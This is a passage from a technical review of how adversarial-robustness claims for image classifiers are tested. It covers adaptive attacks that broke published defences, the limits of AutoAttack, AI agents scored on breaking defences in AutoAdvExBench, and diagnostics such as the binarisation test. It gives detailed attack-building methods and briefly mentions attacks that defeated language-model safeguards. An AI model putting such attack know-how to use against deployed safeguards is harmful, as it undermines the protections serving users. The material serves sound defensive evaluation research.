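CrossMax, a new voting rule, combines the predictions. It first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, so that no layer can dominate. It then does the same for each class, subtracting the class's highest remaining value across the layers from all of that class's values, to keep any one class from dominating. Finally, it scores each class by its median value, or by its third-highest value when combining layers of one network. The following invented example uses the median.

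| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer C (fooled) | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Plain average | 3 | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

With a plain average, the fooled layer decides the result and the model answers "dog". With CrossMax it answers "cat".

The same rule hides information from an attacker. In the example, the cat's score of 0 doesn't respond to small changes, and the dog's score of −1 comes from layer B alone, so the gradient shows how to fool layer B but not layer A. The layer that supplies the median can also change from one step to the next, so the gradient may change abruptly.

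Fort and Lakshminarayanan had some reason to trust their scores. They used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, and attacks with no limit on perturbation size turned a blank image into a recognisable picture of the target class, as often happens with robust models. They also tested CrossMax with its steps removed or reordered, and concluded that it was "very likely not accidentally masking gradients". But CrossMax would raise accuracy under these attacks whether it made the model robust or merely blocked the attacks, so this comparison can't be used to rule out gradient masking.

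Their own results give reason to doubt the CIFAR-100 model's 48.16%, because they also include lower accuracies of 40.63% and 37.32% for the two attacks in the suite. The 48.16% apparently comes from running the finished attack images through the model again, which gives the random steps another chance to undo the attack. RobustBench's rules would also have excluded the defence from the leaderboard because its output is random.

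### How the defence failed

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and plotted the loss around an image. The surface was full of spikes, where any attack that follows the gradient would get stuck. Most of the spikes disappeared when they held the defence's random choices fixed. Averaging over many random draws also smoothed the surface, though small spikes remained.

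They then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and tried the resulting images on the real defence. These images worked much better than images made by attacking the defence directly. If CrossMax had made the model robust, they should have failed. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at a budget of 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
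| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the plain-average version, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image, including a similar Auto-PGD attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Ordinary PGD with 500 steps already beat AutoAttack, probably because the extra steps helped it cope with the randomness. The rest of the attack also used existing techniques. Each figure comes from only 100 images and could be several points off, but that error is small compared with the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10. PGD training scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, which makes it far more robust than this defence without PGD training.

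Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a model can produce the recognisable pictures without being robust, although robust models often produce them. An earlier defence, ME-Net, had produced interpretable changes despite its low robustness.

### A mistake in the attack

The first version of the attack had an error that made the defence look even weaker. It ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of up to 8/255 from the previous round's image instead of from the original. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured changes of about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255. The near-zero accuracy in that first version was therefore meaningless, and Zhang and colleagues withdrew it. The figures in the table come from their corrected version.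 They now save the attacked images and use a separate program to check them against the original images and the original defence.

A broken image proves a weakness only if it stays within the budget, so a tester should always measure the finished change.

Fort maintains that the defence has some real robustness. With correctly limited attacks, he measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that used all 54 layers. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the larger models because nobody had released them, so the two results are compatible. Even Fort's figure might be less than half of the 48% the original paper reported.

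He also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as errors, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of labels. Most people saw a road where the original showed a house, and a mountain where it showed the sea. Two images and a short list of answers are weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their changes were interpretable and others weren't. If a budget of 8/255 changes the true class of some small images, it makes every model's score look too low, including the scores of models competing with Fort's defence.

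### An ensemble that looked better under AutoAttack

In *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022) questioned an AutoAttack score that favoured their own models. They trained students on the outputs of robust teachers, and some students learned from four adversarially trained networks combined. To test whether this combined teacher was itself more robust than a single network, they attacked both on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

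| | Unaltered images | PGD, 7 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 84.22% | 53.56% | 46.99% |
| Four networks combined | 81.86% | 52.74% | 51.58% |

The combined teacher was slightly less accurate than the single network under seven-step PGD, but almost 5 points more accurate under AutoAttack. AutoAttack normally finds many adversarial examples that seven-step PGD misses. It lowered the single network's accuracy by a further 6.6 points, but the combined teacher's by only 1.2. Maroto and colleagues noticed that AutoAttack's black-box part had been ineffective, and called for further tests with attacks adapted to the ensemble.

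Maroto and colleagues were right to doubt the figure, though a weak Square Attack probably isn't the full explanation. On the PGD-trained network in the 2020 tests, Square Attack left 53.10% accuracy, and AutoAttack's result came almost entirely from the gradient attacks. Those attacks must have done badly on the combined teacher too, unless it really was more robust. The cause may be that the researchers combine the networks by averaging their probabilities. AutoAttack is designed for logits, and its attacks can be weaker on probabilities, but the researchers don't say which they gave it. Their conclusions about students don't depend on the teacher's score. Under AutoAttack, the student of four teachers kept 47.96% accuracy, compared with 47.66% for the student of one.

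### A minimum test or a sufficient one?

Croce and Hein wrote that AutoAttack should become "the minimal test for any new defense". Zhang and colleagues consider standard tools like AutoAttack tempting but insufficient. The practical disagreement is over when passing AutoAttack is enough to support a claim of robustness, which seems to depend on the kind of defence.

AutoAttack's figures have held up well for adversarially trained models without random steps. In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried to improve on its Auto-PGD attacks by starting with the cross-entropy loss and then switching to DLR. On a large CIFAR-10 model, their best version left 70.74% accuracy in about 23 minutes, while the targeted attack needed 165 minutes to reach 70.73%. But the new attack found almost no weaknesses that AutoAttack had missed. When they ran it alongside the targeted attack in place of the old untargeted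 one, the result changed by less than 0.1 points on each of 12 models.

Other defences are much less predictable. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) studies models with an added network in front of the classifier, which resist gradient attacks even though they are fully differentiable. It warns that Square Attack can't be relied on where gradient attacks fail, because it can be weak against random ensembles of models that mask their gradients. Such an ensemble could defeat all four parts of AutoAttack at once, although on most models each part can succeed where the others fail.

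Talluri lists the reliability of fixed suites among five contradictions in the research literature, but some of the evidence he cites concerns a different question. One study ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths against 16 models, and found that accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. This shows that a model can resist small pixel changes and still fail against other kinds of change, but it isn't evidence that AutoAttack mismeasures robustness to the small pixel changes it tests.

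Talluri also writes that the margin decomposition attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. This seems to conflict with the results of Ma and colleagues, who introduced that attack and found that it added very little to AutoAttack.

Some researchers still don't run AutoAttack, even though it is the minimum test. In their 2026 paper on Lipschitz training, Khan and colleagues describe the 2020 re-evaluation and its large drops in accuracy, but they test their own classifiers only with FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their best MNIST model kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.2. AutoAttack would have shown whether that figure holds under a stronger test.

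A fixed suite also becomes easier to pass as more people use it. Choosing defences by their AutoAttack score favours any that happen to block its four attacks, just as choosing by PGD accuracy favours those that stall PGD. A malicious client in federated training could aim to block just those four attacks, since AutoAttack's code and settings are all public.

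## Attacks designed for one defence, by people and by AI agents

Because a weak defence can pass AutoAttack, a convincing test also needs an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed such attacks for thirteen defences accepted at leading conferences and found that all were weaker than claimed. Most of the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

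Almost no teams proposing defences used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But they often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, but applied them better. Twelve of the thirteen teams whose defences they tested replied and confirmed the results.

The table shows six of the defences on CIFAR-10. The budget was about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01. The k-winners-take-all and ME-Net models also used adversarial training.

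| Defence | How it works | Earlier accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each answer a different yes-or-no question | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in how they rank the wrong classes | 48% | 0% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
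| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others and averages the results | 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a separate detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

The last three defences kept some accuracy, but probably not because of anything new in them. The classifier behind mixup inference had 42.5% accuracy without it. Ordinary adversarial training gives ME-Net's architecture more than 40%, and also does better than the 37% in the last row.

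### How to build the attack

The attacker first works out which parts of the defence matter. One of the thirteen defences, a classifier made from generative models, scored each class by adding four terms. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of these terms differed much between classes. When they ran PGD against that term alone, accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Reading a defence's code can reveal more than reading its paper. The implementation of the error-correcting codes defence passed the networks' outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms, and rounding errors ruined the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and used Carlini and Wagner's difference of logits as the loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five random starts, reduced it to below 5%.

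The attacker then needs a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. The original evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training did not use such a loss. In one version of the defence, each class $i$ has a detector that gives the image a score $h_i$. The model picks the class with the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The original attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, $\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 2. An attack that adds 7 to both raises this loss from 2 to 9, but the model still answers correctly because the correct class now scores 12.

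Tramèr and colleagues aimed at each wrong class $t$ separately and maximised

$$h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x').$$

This quantity is positive only when the model picks class $t$. Once it was positive, the attack raised $h_t$ further so that the model wouldn't reject the image. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

Tramèr and colleagues also kept every attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent, because when a simple attack fails, there are fewer possible faults to check. Another defence rejected an image if random noise changed the model's output too much, or if an attack needed too many steps to change its class. Its inventors had tried to beat both checks with a four-term loss. Tramèr and colleagues made a confident adversarial example and used a binary search to move it back towards the original until it passed both checks. The model misclassified every resulting image and rejected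 none.

Even with a good loss, an attack can make a defence look more robust than it is by stopping too early. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity used only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Running the attack three times on each image brought it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

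### First case: a model that measures distances

One of the thirteen defences was Pang and colleagues' training loss, which had resisted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy in Croce and Hein's tests.

The network turns an image into a list of features, $g(x)$. Each class has a fixed point $\mu_i$ among the possible features, and the model picks the class whose point is nearest. To run standard attacks, the inventors treated the negative distances as logits:

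$$z_i = -\|g(x) - \mu_i\|_2.$$

Tramèr and colleagues looked at these logits and found the largest near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded them of defensive distillation.

Dividing the logits by a constant had broken distillation, but here it only reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. The 24% is much lower than the 89.48% that Croce and Hein measured with Auto-PGD, so the attacks or the models must have differed. Tramèr and colleagues don't explain why division helped so little. The wrong logits may all have been about equal. If so, each wrong class would get about the same weight after division, and the attack would pull the features towards nine points at once.

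They then dropped the softmax and aimed at one wrong class $t$ at a time by minimising

$$\|g(x') - \mu_t\|_2^2.$$

If the distance between the features and the wrong class's point reaches zero, the model must predict that class. Accuracy fell below 0.5%.

### Second case: a network full of jumps

Xiao and colleagues designed k-winners-take-all to make gradients useless. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, each layer keeps the largest tenth of its values and sets the others to zero.

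Xiao and colleagues had tested the defence with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks from a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can't refute the 50% accuracy that Xiao and colleagues claimed.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the correct class's lead over the other classes as they changed an image by at most 0.1%. The lead stayed almost level for a short stretch, jumped, and stayed level again. The gradient describes only the current stretch, so the attack can't use it to predict the effect of the next jump.

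An attacker needs the trend over a wider range. Suppose that brightening a pixel in steps of 0.005 gives leads of 3, 4, 1, 2 and −1. The slope is zero on every stretch, but the overall trend is downwards. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the trend at each of the attack's 100 steps by averaging over 20,000 random changes, each about as large as the budget. This cut accuracy to 0.16%, whereas AutoAttack had left it at 18.50% on a model of this type.

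The attack needs about two million network evaluations per image. Its results also showed that the defence had cancelled the benefit of adversarial training, probably because the model had trained against a weak attack, as with thermometer encoding.

### Skill, comparison and when to stop

The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the skill of whoever builds it, and a defence's inventors have little incentive to keep attacking their own work. Experts make mistakes too. Tramèr and colleagues admit that they overlooked a much simpler attack on the generative classifier, and the attack that broke Ensemble Everything Everywhere at first exceeded the allowed budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) also criticises robustness tests for using mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets.

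Tramèr and colleagues reply, in effect, that people can learn the skill. They suspect that inventors of defences copied old attacks because earlier papers had published only the final, successful version. Their own paper therefore includes first guesses, failed attempts and exercises for the reader. That doesn't seem to have been enough, as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) still finds that many evaluations lack rigour. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with language-model safeguards, where twelve published defences failed against attacks tuned to each one.

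Another objection is that the results are hard to compare. If one defence keeps 37% accuracy and another keeps 43.9%, each under its own attack, the second may have faced a weaker attack. A fixed suite gives every model the same test. Tramèr and colleagues reply with an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that blocks it. AutoAttack had only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely, and it can't run directly on defences that reject suspicious images. They would keep standard attacks only as a basic check. Their reply is fair for unusual defences, but it doesn't solve the problem of ranking defences.

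The search for a better attack also has no clear stopping point. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge this and explain why they stopped at 37% accuracy for asymmetrical adversarial training. The defence and their attack were both simple, and the defence showed no sign of gradient masking. Doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point. When they removed the limit on perturbation size, their attacks turned images into recognisable pictures of the target class.

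The last reason is weak, as ME-Net and Ensemble Everything Everywhere showed. The other reasons make a much stronger attack less likely, but don't rule it out.

### Can AI agents do it?

AI agents might help if too few people have the skill or patience to design adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated", but they were thinking of fixed tools such as AutoAttack. An agent based on a language model can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

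Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to measure this. They searched more than 600,000 papers, picked 211 varied defences with public code, and got 46 to run. Most of the other defences failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. Some of the 46 had more than one implementation, so the benchmark has 51 implementations of them. It also includes 24 exercises from a Google course, whose teachers had rewritten published defences to make them easy to analyse.

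For each defence, the agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the usual budget. It succeeds if the model's accuracy falls below half its original value. The agent works in four stages:

1. Run the defended model on an image in a standard format.
2. Make the model differentiable, so that it has a gradient.
3. Try a single step of FGSM, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
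4. Extend this to an attack with many steps, such as PGD.

The last two rows of the table come from the final version of the paper, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published in July, four months after the first results.

| Language model | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
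| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is approximate because the March version gives both six and nine as the number of real defences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke. The agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

### Why real code was harder

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage on 31 of the 51 real defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11, so half of its 40 failures came before it tried to compute a gradient. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 31% of the other 35.

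The later failures look more like those of human evaluators. In one case, the agent gave a non-differentiable step a made-up gradient that was nonzero but unrelated to fooling the model. When the gradient existed but did not help the attack, the agent never found the cause.

Together, the agents in the March version broke 14 real defences. These included mixup inference and k-winners-take-all, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced to 2.0% accuracy. The agents failed against error-correcting codes and Pang and colleagues' loss, although Tramèr and colleagues had published successful attacks on both. They barely affected Ensemble Everything Everywhere, whose accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.7%. The language models may have seen published attacks during training, but this probably didn't help much, because an agent's success rate hardly changed even when Carlini and colleagues gave it the paper describing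 an attack.

The rule for success also makes the agents look worse than they were. The benchmark's TRADES model classifies 85.4% of unaltered images correctly, so an agent has to push accuracy below 42.7%. AutoAttack left the best-known TRADES model at 53.08%, so an agent that reached 57.2% had built a fairly good attack, yet it counts as a failure. Several other real defences also use adversarial training, so even a perfect attacker would probably score well below 100%. These stronger models, rather than messy code, may explain part of the gap between exercises and real code.

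All these scores come from models released by mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published one for a 2026 model. The public table of agent logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, has no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In April 2026, Talluri still used the March 2025 figures and listed the gap between exercises and real code as an open problem.

Current agents would probably do much better, because the biggest obstacle in 2025 was getting old research code to run, which is ordinary software work. On the related task of attacking language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents wrote algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. This evidence doesn't show how many of the 51 image defences a 2026 agent could break.

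## Testing whether an attack was able to succeed

When an attack fails, the accuracy figure doesn't show whether the model is robust or the attack is weak. Running more attacks may not resolve this, because they can be weak too. Testers also need to test the attack itself. They can check that its results are consistent, plant an input that fools the model and see whether the attack finds it, or record what the attack does at each step. These tests can show that an attack was too weak, but they can't prove that it was strong enough.

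### Larger budgets and more steps

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a model's gradients are misleading an attack, two of which concern the budget. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so raising it should never make the attack less successful. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy at increasing budgets until accuracy reaches zero.

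Suppose accuracy under PGD is 82% at a budget of 0.3 and still 70% at a budget of 1, which lets the attack change the input into any image. The attack must be failing at the larger budget, so the 82% is unreliable too. Even if accuracy reaches zero at a budget of 1, the attack may still miss most of the inputs within 0.3 that fool the model.

The third sign is that a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps, which usually means that the longer attack got stuck. Carlini and colleagues also advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the model misclassifies more images. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, they expect gradient attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though the attack on one defence needed a million. An attack whose gradient is zero passes the doubling check, because it seems to have converged.

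### Comparing attacks image by image

Athalye and colleagues' fourth sign is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one, even though a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Carlini and colleagues want testers to compare the two attacks on each image, because averages can hide the problem. In this invented example, the model classifies all 1,000 images correctly before the attacks.

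| | Gradient attack succeeds | Gradient attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attack succeeds | 180 | 120 |
| Black-box attack fails | 220 | 480 |

The gradient attack broke 400 images and the black-box attack broke 300, so the averages look normal. But the black-box attack broke 120 images that the gradient attack missed. Something must have stopped the gradient attack from succeeding on those 120 images, and the tester should look for what the images have in common.

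The comparison is uninformative if both attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues warn that this can happen with randomised models, which were the most common obstacle to gradient-free attacks in 2019.

### Random search

The fifth sign is that random guessing finds inputs that fool the model but that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points within the budget. Suppose PGD fails on 100 images, and a tester tries 100,000 random changes on each. If the random changes fool the model on four of the images, the tester should also distrust PGD's result on the other 96.

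A failed random search is very weak evidence of robustness. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. In a simple model, moving any one value by the full budget changes the correct class's lead by one unit, up or down. An attacker who moves every value in the right direction can reduce the lead by 3,072. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they typically change the lead by only about 32. If the lead is 320, a gradient attack needs about a tenth of the budget. A random draw would need to have ten times its typical effect, which happens about once in 10²³ draws.

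### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues include these checks in a much longer list, which they divide into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases. For a defence that uses randomness, they suggest fixing the random choices and attacking again. If the attack still fails, the attack is probably faulty. For a defence with several parts, testers can remove the parts that are supposed to provide robustness and check that the attack breaks what remains. They also recommend that researchers publish their code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as testing them.

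Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some useless defences to satisfy every item, while PGD training, one of the strongest defences known, does not satisfy them all. They therefore urge researchers to think about each item rather than just tick it off.

### A 2026 defence that passed three checks

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) present A3, a small module that weakens some of the signals inside a network. To rule out masked gradients, they ran three of the checks. Accuracy fell as they raised the number of PGD steps from 1 to 200 and the budget from 2/255 to 64/255. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was less effective than AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks. They conclude that A3 doesn't depend on masking.

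The paper's own CIFAR-10 results show that PGD exaggerates A3's benefit. The last row of the table is for a network trained with A3 but tested with the module switched off.

| Model | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 49.12% | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| PGD training with A3 | 58.66% | 57.01% | 47.28% |
| The same, A3 switched off | 51.56% | 48.87% | 46.72% |

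A3 improves accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by 3 points under AutoAttack. Switching the module on at test time adds 7.1 points under PGD and 0.6 under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent benefit at that stage comes from weakening PGD.

One possible reason is that A3 makes the model less confident. Its average confidence in correct answers on unaltered images fell from 84% to 71%. Logits that are too close together can make PGD push the image towards many wrong classes rather than one, as probably happened with GAIRAT. Rescaling the logits would test this explanation.

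The three checks did not detect the problem because they only test whether the results come in the right order. PGD with 100 steps was stronger than PGD with 20, as expected, but accuracy under it was still almost 10 points higher than under AutoAttack.

### Planting a fooling input

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a more direct test. They modify the model so that a fooling input certainly exists, and then run the original attack to see whether it finds one. They call this the binarisation test because the modified model has only two classes. For most defences, they proceeded as follows with each test image:

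1. Create 999 randomly altered copies that stay clearly inside the budget.
2. Create one more copy at a corner of the allowed range, where every pixel has moved by the full budget.
3. Run all the copies and the original through the network, and record the features that reach its last layer.
4. Train a new last layer that puts the corner copy in one class and everything else in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
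5. Attack the modified network, starting from the original image.

The corner copy is within the budget and belongs to a different class from the original, so an attack that finds no adversarial example has definitely failed. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also scale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones. Without this step, the modification could remove the very large logits that stall an attack, and the test would miss the problem.

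The test also has to be hard enough. If much of the allowed range fools the modified network, even a poor attack will pass, so Zimmermann and colleagues try a few hundred random points from that range for each image. They can make the test harder by moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the corner copy. On a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, they compared three attacks that had left the original model with 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% accuracy. As they moved the boundary closer, the first two succeeded less often, but the strongest still succeeded every time.

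### Eleven failures out of thirteen

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two after the test showed that the original attacks were weak.

The attack that Sarkar and colleagues used to evaluate their training method found a planted input on only 4% of images. Their code had left some of the network's internal averages updating during the attack, so the model kept changing. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found the planted input on every image, and the model's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

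The other, by Yang and colleagues, uses a detector to reject suspicious images. An attack on such a defence has to pass two versions of the test, one where the planted input must escape the detector and one where it must trigger the detector. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 26% and 63%. An attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

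Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, by Sen and colleagues, the attack pushed each image away from the model's own answer instead of the correct label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't reveal this mistake because the modified network classifies every starting image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, since random points succeeded on more than 75% of images even when the test used 9,999 altered copies instead of 999.

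The test can also fail an attack that is good enough to refute a defence. Four of the improved attacks scored below 95% even though they had greatly reduced the defences' accuracy. A low score therefore shows that the attack misses some inputs that would fool the model, but it doesn't show that the reported accuracy is far off.

Another weakness is that the test reduces the task to two classes, so it can miss an attack that fails because it spreads its effort over nine wrong classes. With only one wrong class to aim at, that attack may pass easily. The test also needs a new design for models without an ordinary last layer, such as those that classify an image by its nearest stored examples.

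### Indicators of attack failure

The binarisation test doesn't explain why an attack failed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six warning signs that a program can check for, and matches each with a fix.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or causes an error | Replace the faulty step when computing gradients |
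| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over many random draws |
| Silent success | The attack finds a fooling input but returns a later one that doesn't work | Keep the best input found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving when the attack stops | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The input fools a substitute model but not the real one | Use a better substitute or loss |
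| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Silent success is an ordinary programming mistake, but Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most popular attack libraries.

To detect incomplete optimisation, they track the lowest loss found so far, $\hat{L}$, in an attack that lowers the loss for a wrong class. After $n$ steps they compute

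$$D = \frac{|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}},$$

and warn the tester if $D$ is at least 1%. Suppose the attack lowers the loss from 5 to 1, and the loss was still 1.2 ten steps before the end. Then $D$ is 0.2/4, or 5%, so the attack needs more steps. If the loss never moves at all, there is no late improvement to detect, and the tester has to rely on the check for zero gradients.

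Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on defences whose original evaluations they knew to be wrong, using 100 test images for each. The table shows five of these defences.

| Defence | Indicators triggered | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
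| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

Attacking the logits directly fixed the attack on distillation, and running 100 steps instead of 10 fixed the one on ensemble diversity. None of the indicators was triggered by an ordinary network, which had 0% accuracy under PGD, or by an adversarially trained one, which had 48%.

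Two indicators still gave warnings for k-winners-take-all after the repairs. These warnings were probably correct, since Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a model of this type to 0.16%. AutoAttack's DLR loss worked poorly against deep neural rejection, a defence that adds a class for suspicious images. The model's logits were often almost equal, which made the loss's denominator tiny. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 20% with the DLR loss and to 2% with cross-entropy.

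The indicators detect only known kinds of failure. Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests, which can't prove that a program has no bugs. A person also has to make the repairs for the last two indicators, because choosing a suitable loss or substitute requires understanding the defence.

False alarms are harder to judge. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six models outside their first set, five of them from RobustBench. With no limit on perturbation size, the attack failed on all ten images for one model and on two to five of the ten for each of the others. Their conclusion that all six robustness figures are unreliable seems too strong, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still work well within 8/255, and AutoAttack's figures for adversarially trained models have mostly held up.

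The number of failed images also predicted the size of the error poorly. The max-margin model had the fewest failures, two out of ten. Its accuracy was 47% to 49% under Auto-PGD, but Ma and colleagues measured 41.51% under the full AutoAttack for a model trained with the same method.

### What the path of an attack reveals

Durgule recorded all 20 steps of PGD to see whether the path reveals more than the final accuracy. Durgule compared an ordinary Fashion-MNIST network with two adversarially trained ones, using 3,000 correctly classified images for each. Under PGD with a budget of 0.2, accuracy was 8.35% for the network trained at a budget of 0.1 and 68.24% for the one trained at 0.2.

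The average loss rose similarly on both adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. But the curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the networks have similar accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%), so one would expect similar curves. They don't show whether curves recorded at 0.2 would have differed.

Durgule's summary also describes the two networks as similar in gradient alignment, which is the similarity between gradients at successive steps. The detailed results show a large difference at the first step. On a scale from −1 to 1, alignment averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 had the higher PGD accuracy despite its less consistent gradients.

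Li and colleagues use a related measure, the average agreement between gradient signs across all pairs of steps, and treat low agreement as evidence of masking. By that standard, the network trained at 0.2 looks suspicious. Either low alignment does not indicate masking here, or the 68.24% is too high. AutoAttack, which Durgule suggests for future work, could help determine which.

Durgule thinks the number of steps before the model makes a mistake separates the networks best. The ordinary network usually failed after the first step. The network trained at 0.1 failed after widely varying numbers of steps, while many images survived all 20 steps on the one trained at 0.2. But the difference between the last two can't be very large at this budget, because their accuracies imply that about 85% and 89% of the images they had classified correctly survived even three runs of PGD.

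Counting steps also can't distinguish a robust model from one on which PGD stalls, because in both cases the model still classifies the images correctly at the last step. Durgule didn't include a model with known gradient masking, so the study doesn't test whether any of these measures would reveal it.

### Screening without a full set of attacks

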